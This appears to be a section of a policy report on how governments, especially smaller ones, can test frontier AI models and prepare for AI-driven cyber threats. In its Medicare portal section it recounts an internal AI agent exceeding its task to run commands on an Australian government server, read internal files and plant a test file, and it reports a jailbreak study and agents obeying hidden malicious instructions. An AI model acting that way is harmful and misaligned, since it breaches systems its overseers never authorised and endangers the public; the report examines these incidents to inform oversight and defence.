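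Published evidence is also a weak measure of testers' skill. Testers who missed a dangerous ability could still publish a report, and the researchers did not repeat anyone's tests. The method can underestimate capacity too, because it cannot count tests that an intelligence agency runs in secret.

### Testing bodies in other countries

Several countries in the comparison have young or small testing bodies. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, less per year than CAISI's $10 million. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 and planned to employ about 30 people. Japan founded one in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to a university research centre that year. India announced an institute in January 2025 that would spread its work among universities and other partners. Australia's institute began work in early 2026.

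Kenya, which is not in the comparison, helped found the international network of institutes in 2024 without a dedicated institute of its own. Brazil was not a founding member. These facts are mostly launch dates and plans, and do not show how many people in each country could run a difficult test today.

Fewer governments have early access to models than have a testing body. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a British minister told the House of Lords in June that very few organisations, including UK AISI, had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before their release. If CEPA is right, none of the institutes in these eight countries tested Mythos early. Some may have tested another developer's model without announcing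 it.

### How Britain lost and regained access

Britain's institute has more money and experience than any of these, but its skill did not guarantee access. After the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, a House of Commons committee warned that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, MLex reported.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had not taken part in Anthropic's pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the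 United States had the model. The company had therefore restricted access by country, regardless of the testers' skill.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Mint presents Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 as compliance with the request, but it is unclear from the reports whether the request came before 1 September.

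The official's explanation matters to every country that depends on an ally for access. If the United States repairs its own systems first, its partners lose the lead time those repairs take, even if they later receive the model.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit calls this a reversal of American policy. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for it, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. He was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because Britain depends on other people's technology. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name every model under evaluation, so it was unclear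 whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

The institute still had access to at least OpenAI's models in November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Its skill probably helped, since developers get useful free testing from it. But it was just as skilled in September, and the change by October resulted from talks between governments and companies. A smaller country would find it harder to get the same people to attend such talks.

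### The Medicare portal

Australia had a testing institute and an agreement with Britain's institute when an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found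 no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The portal stayed online for another 88 days, which fall into three periods.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody noticed until OpenAI reviewed its old test and training runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told the government |
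| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, received the warning, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline |

OpenAI sent its warning at 2.42am to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach the following week. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

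Early access to a finished model would probably not have prevented the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that it happened while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model. Australian testers would have needed that model by June, while it was still an internal copy. Even then, they might have learned that the agent tended to exceed its limits, but not which website it would attack. Searching the portal for flaws would have been a more direct defence. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

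A duty to report would have helped more, but it would not have prevented the first 54 days of the delay. If Australian law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the warning would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

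A duty to report what a company finds could discourage it from looking. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A less careful company could avoid the cost and embarrassment by not checking. A useful law would therefore also require developers to keep records of their agents' actions and review them promptly. Australia was considering mandatory reporting in October, and OpenAI said it would welcome such a requirement.

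Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned that it was better to warn people even when its information was incomplete. It would be reasonable for the law to require the same, provided that a company can correct an early report without a penalty.

### Sharing, borrowing and buying tests

A government that wants test results without building a full testing body has five main options. The costs in the table are rough estimates, explained below it.

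| Option | Cost to one government | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests with other institutes | A few staff | Months | Good, but mostly limited to models already available |
| An ally's results | Almost nothing | Days after the ally publishes them | Low, since the ally decides what to test and share |
| Private evaluators | About $120,000 per model for one kind of risk | Weeks | Depends on the evaluator's ties to developers |
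| A regional testing body | About $790,000 a year each for ten states | Years to set up, then weeks per test | High, if members can agree |
| Testing open-weight models | About $20,000 of computing per test, plus staff | Weeks, but only after release | Highest, since nobody's permission is needed |

Ten governments and the EU's institutions cannot realistically each test every model, so the institutes share some of the work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its early exercises used open-weight models. One covered ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. A small country can contribute speakers and local knowledge that the large institutes lack. In July 2025 members moved on to testing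 agents, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on automated evaluations.

Members of the network can share testing methods more easily than access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has published parts of its testing software, which saves other institutes months of engineering. But membership does not oblige a developer to give anyone access to an unreleased model. Joint exercises take time to organise, so they are better for training testers than for answering an urgent question about a model due out next week.

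Governments without their own testers can use an ally's published results. Britain published the results of its test of Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. By 15 April its ministers had written to businesses to warn that models could now do work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). Any government could pass on the same warning the same day at no cost. In May, Britain agreed to work more closely with Australia's institute, and its technology secretary spoke of cooperating with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

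However, a published result may not apply to the reader's own systems. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI's Zero Energy range had all its machines on the company's premises, which the institute called unusual. A ministry that runs its services in the cloud can learn from the result that attacks are improving, but not whether its own defences would stop them. The ally may also keep the most serious findings secret, or lose access, as Britain partly did in September.

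**Private evaluators.** If one test takes four people three weeks (15 working days), as in the earlier staffing estimate, and a contractor charges $2,000 per person per day, the fee is 4 × 15 × $2,000 = $120,000, excluding computing costs. That is cheap for a government with one or two pressing questions. Testing 12 models a year for four risks each would cost almost $5.8 million, not far below the $7.9 million annual cost of a permanent team that also builds its own tests.

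A government can hire a skilled contractor, but the developer still decides whether the contractor may test an unreleased model. Evaluators such as Irregular also work with developers, and may hesitate to publish a harsh result about a company they depend on. A government can require a contractor to disclose those ties and hand over its test transcripts. The government also needs at least two or three technical staff of its own to decide what the contractor should test and to recognize poor work.

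If ten states formed a regional body and split the cost of the 45-person team equally, each would pay about $790,000 a year. Together they would also be a larger market, which would give developers more reason to cooperate. In the EU, the AI Office can demand access to models on behalf of 27 countries. Most other regional groups have no comparable law or common court, and their members would first have to agree on where the team works, who sees a classified finding and who gets the first warning.

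In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes pooling on a world scale. His International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, would grow out of the network of institutes. It would begin with evaluations and later check that states followed agreed safeguards. States that took part would get access to advanced chips in return. Belfield admits that this could take decades, and that the plan would be much less effective if frontier training stopped needing huge amounts of computing. Countries might also refuse to join an agency whose main incentive depends on the few states that control the chip supply.

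China's government has supported a different organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, and its stated purposes include safe AI development. It could offer its members shared testing, but a state that relied on it would have to consider the influence of China, which hosts the organisation and has leading AI companies of its own. A state that relied on American or British help would have to consider the same issue.

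A government can test open-weight models without the developer's help. For its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their task.

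The American government had told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems, and a finding that a Chinese rival is unsafe benefits American companies. But anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and check the finding. Running a model with a trillion weights takes two eight-chip servers. Renting both continuously for three weeks would cost about $20,000, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip per hour.

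Testing open-weight models also gives an indirect view of closed ones. Open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured through most of 2025. A country that tests the newest open-weight model learns roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago. It also learns what criminals can do now with a model that no company can switch off. The results come too late for an early warning, but they can still help because many organisations have flaws that have gone unrepaired for years.

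A government starting with a handful of technical staff can sensibly combine an ally's published results with its own tests of open-weight models. The published results are almost free, and running tests gives staff enough practice to judge them. The government can then use contractors to answer an occasional question about a particular national system.

### Preparing without any tests

A government can repair a software flaw without knowing which AI model found it. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. To respond, a small state needed a list of its websites that used PHP, someone with the authority to take them offline that day, and staff to install the repair; testing the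 models would have added little.

After the Zero Energy tests, Britain's NCSC gave advice that any government could follow. As Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, organisations should take services off the internet if they do not need to be there, know who owns each service that remains, and deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. They should also take old systems offline if nobody can scan, repair or monitor them properly. The NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

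Following this advice can still be expensive. A tax office may depend on a 20-year-old system that can't be switched off without stopping payments and may take years to replace. A government with limited money can first replace the systems whose failure would hurt people most, and put the rest behind a private network. It can also use AI models already on sale to search its own code for flaws, as long as it has people to check the results and make repairs. Rich countries need to do the same work. Attackers using AI recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

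Incident response is cheaper to improve. Australia could have saved almost a day and a half if someone had been watching the inbox that received OpenAI's email. A government can publish one emergency address for all its agencies, staff it day and night, and give it to every large AI developer. The people who answer it need a list of officials to call and permission to disconnect a system before they have confirmed every detail. They can rehearse with a mock warning sent in the middle of the night.

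Procurement rules give a small state some influence over companies it could not otherwise compel to act. A ministry that buys an AI service can require the supplier to report any breach of a government system within 72 hours, including breaches by models the ministry did not buy. It can also ask which outsiders tested the model, for how long and with which safeguards, and keep the right to suspend the service. A small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, so neighbouring states could agree on the same clauses and buy together. A developer that sells nothing to the government would have to report breaches only if the country's law required it, and that law would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there.
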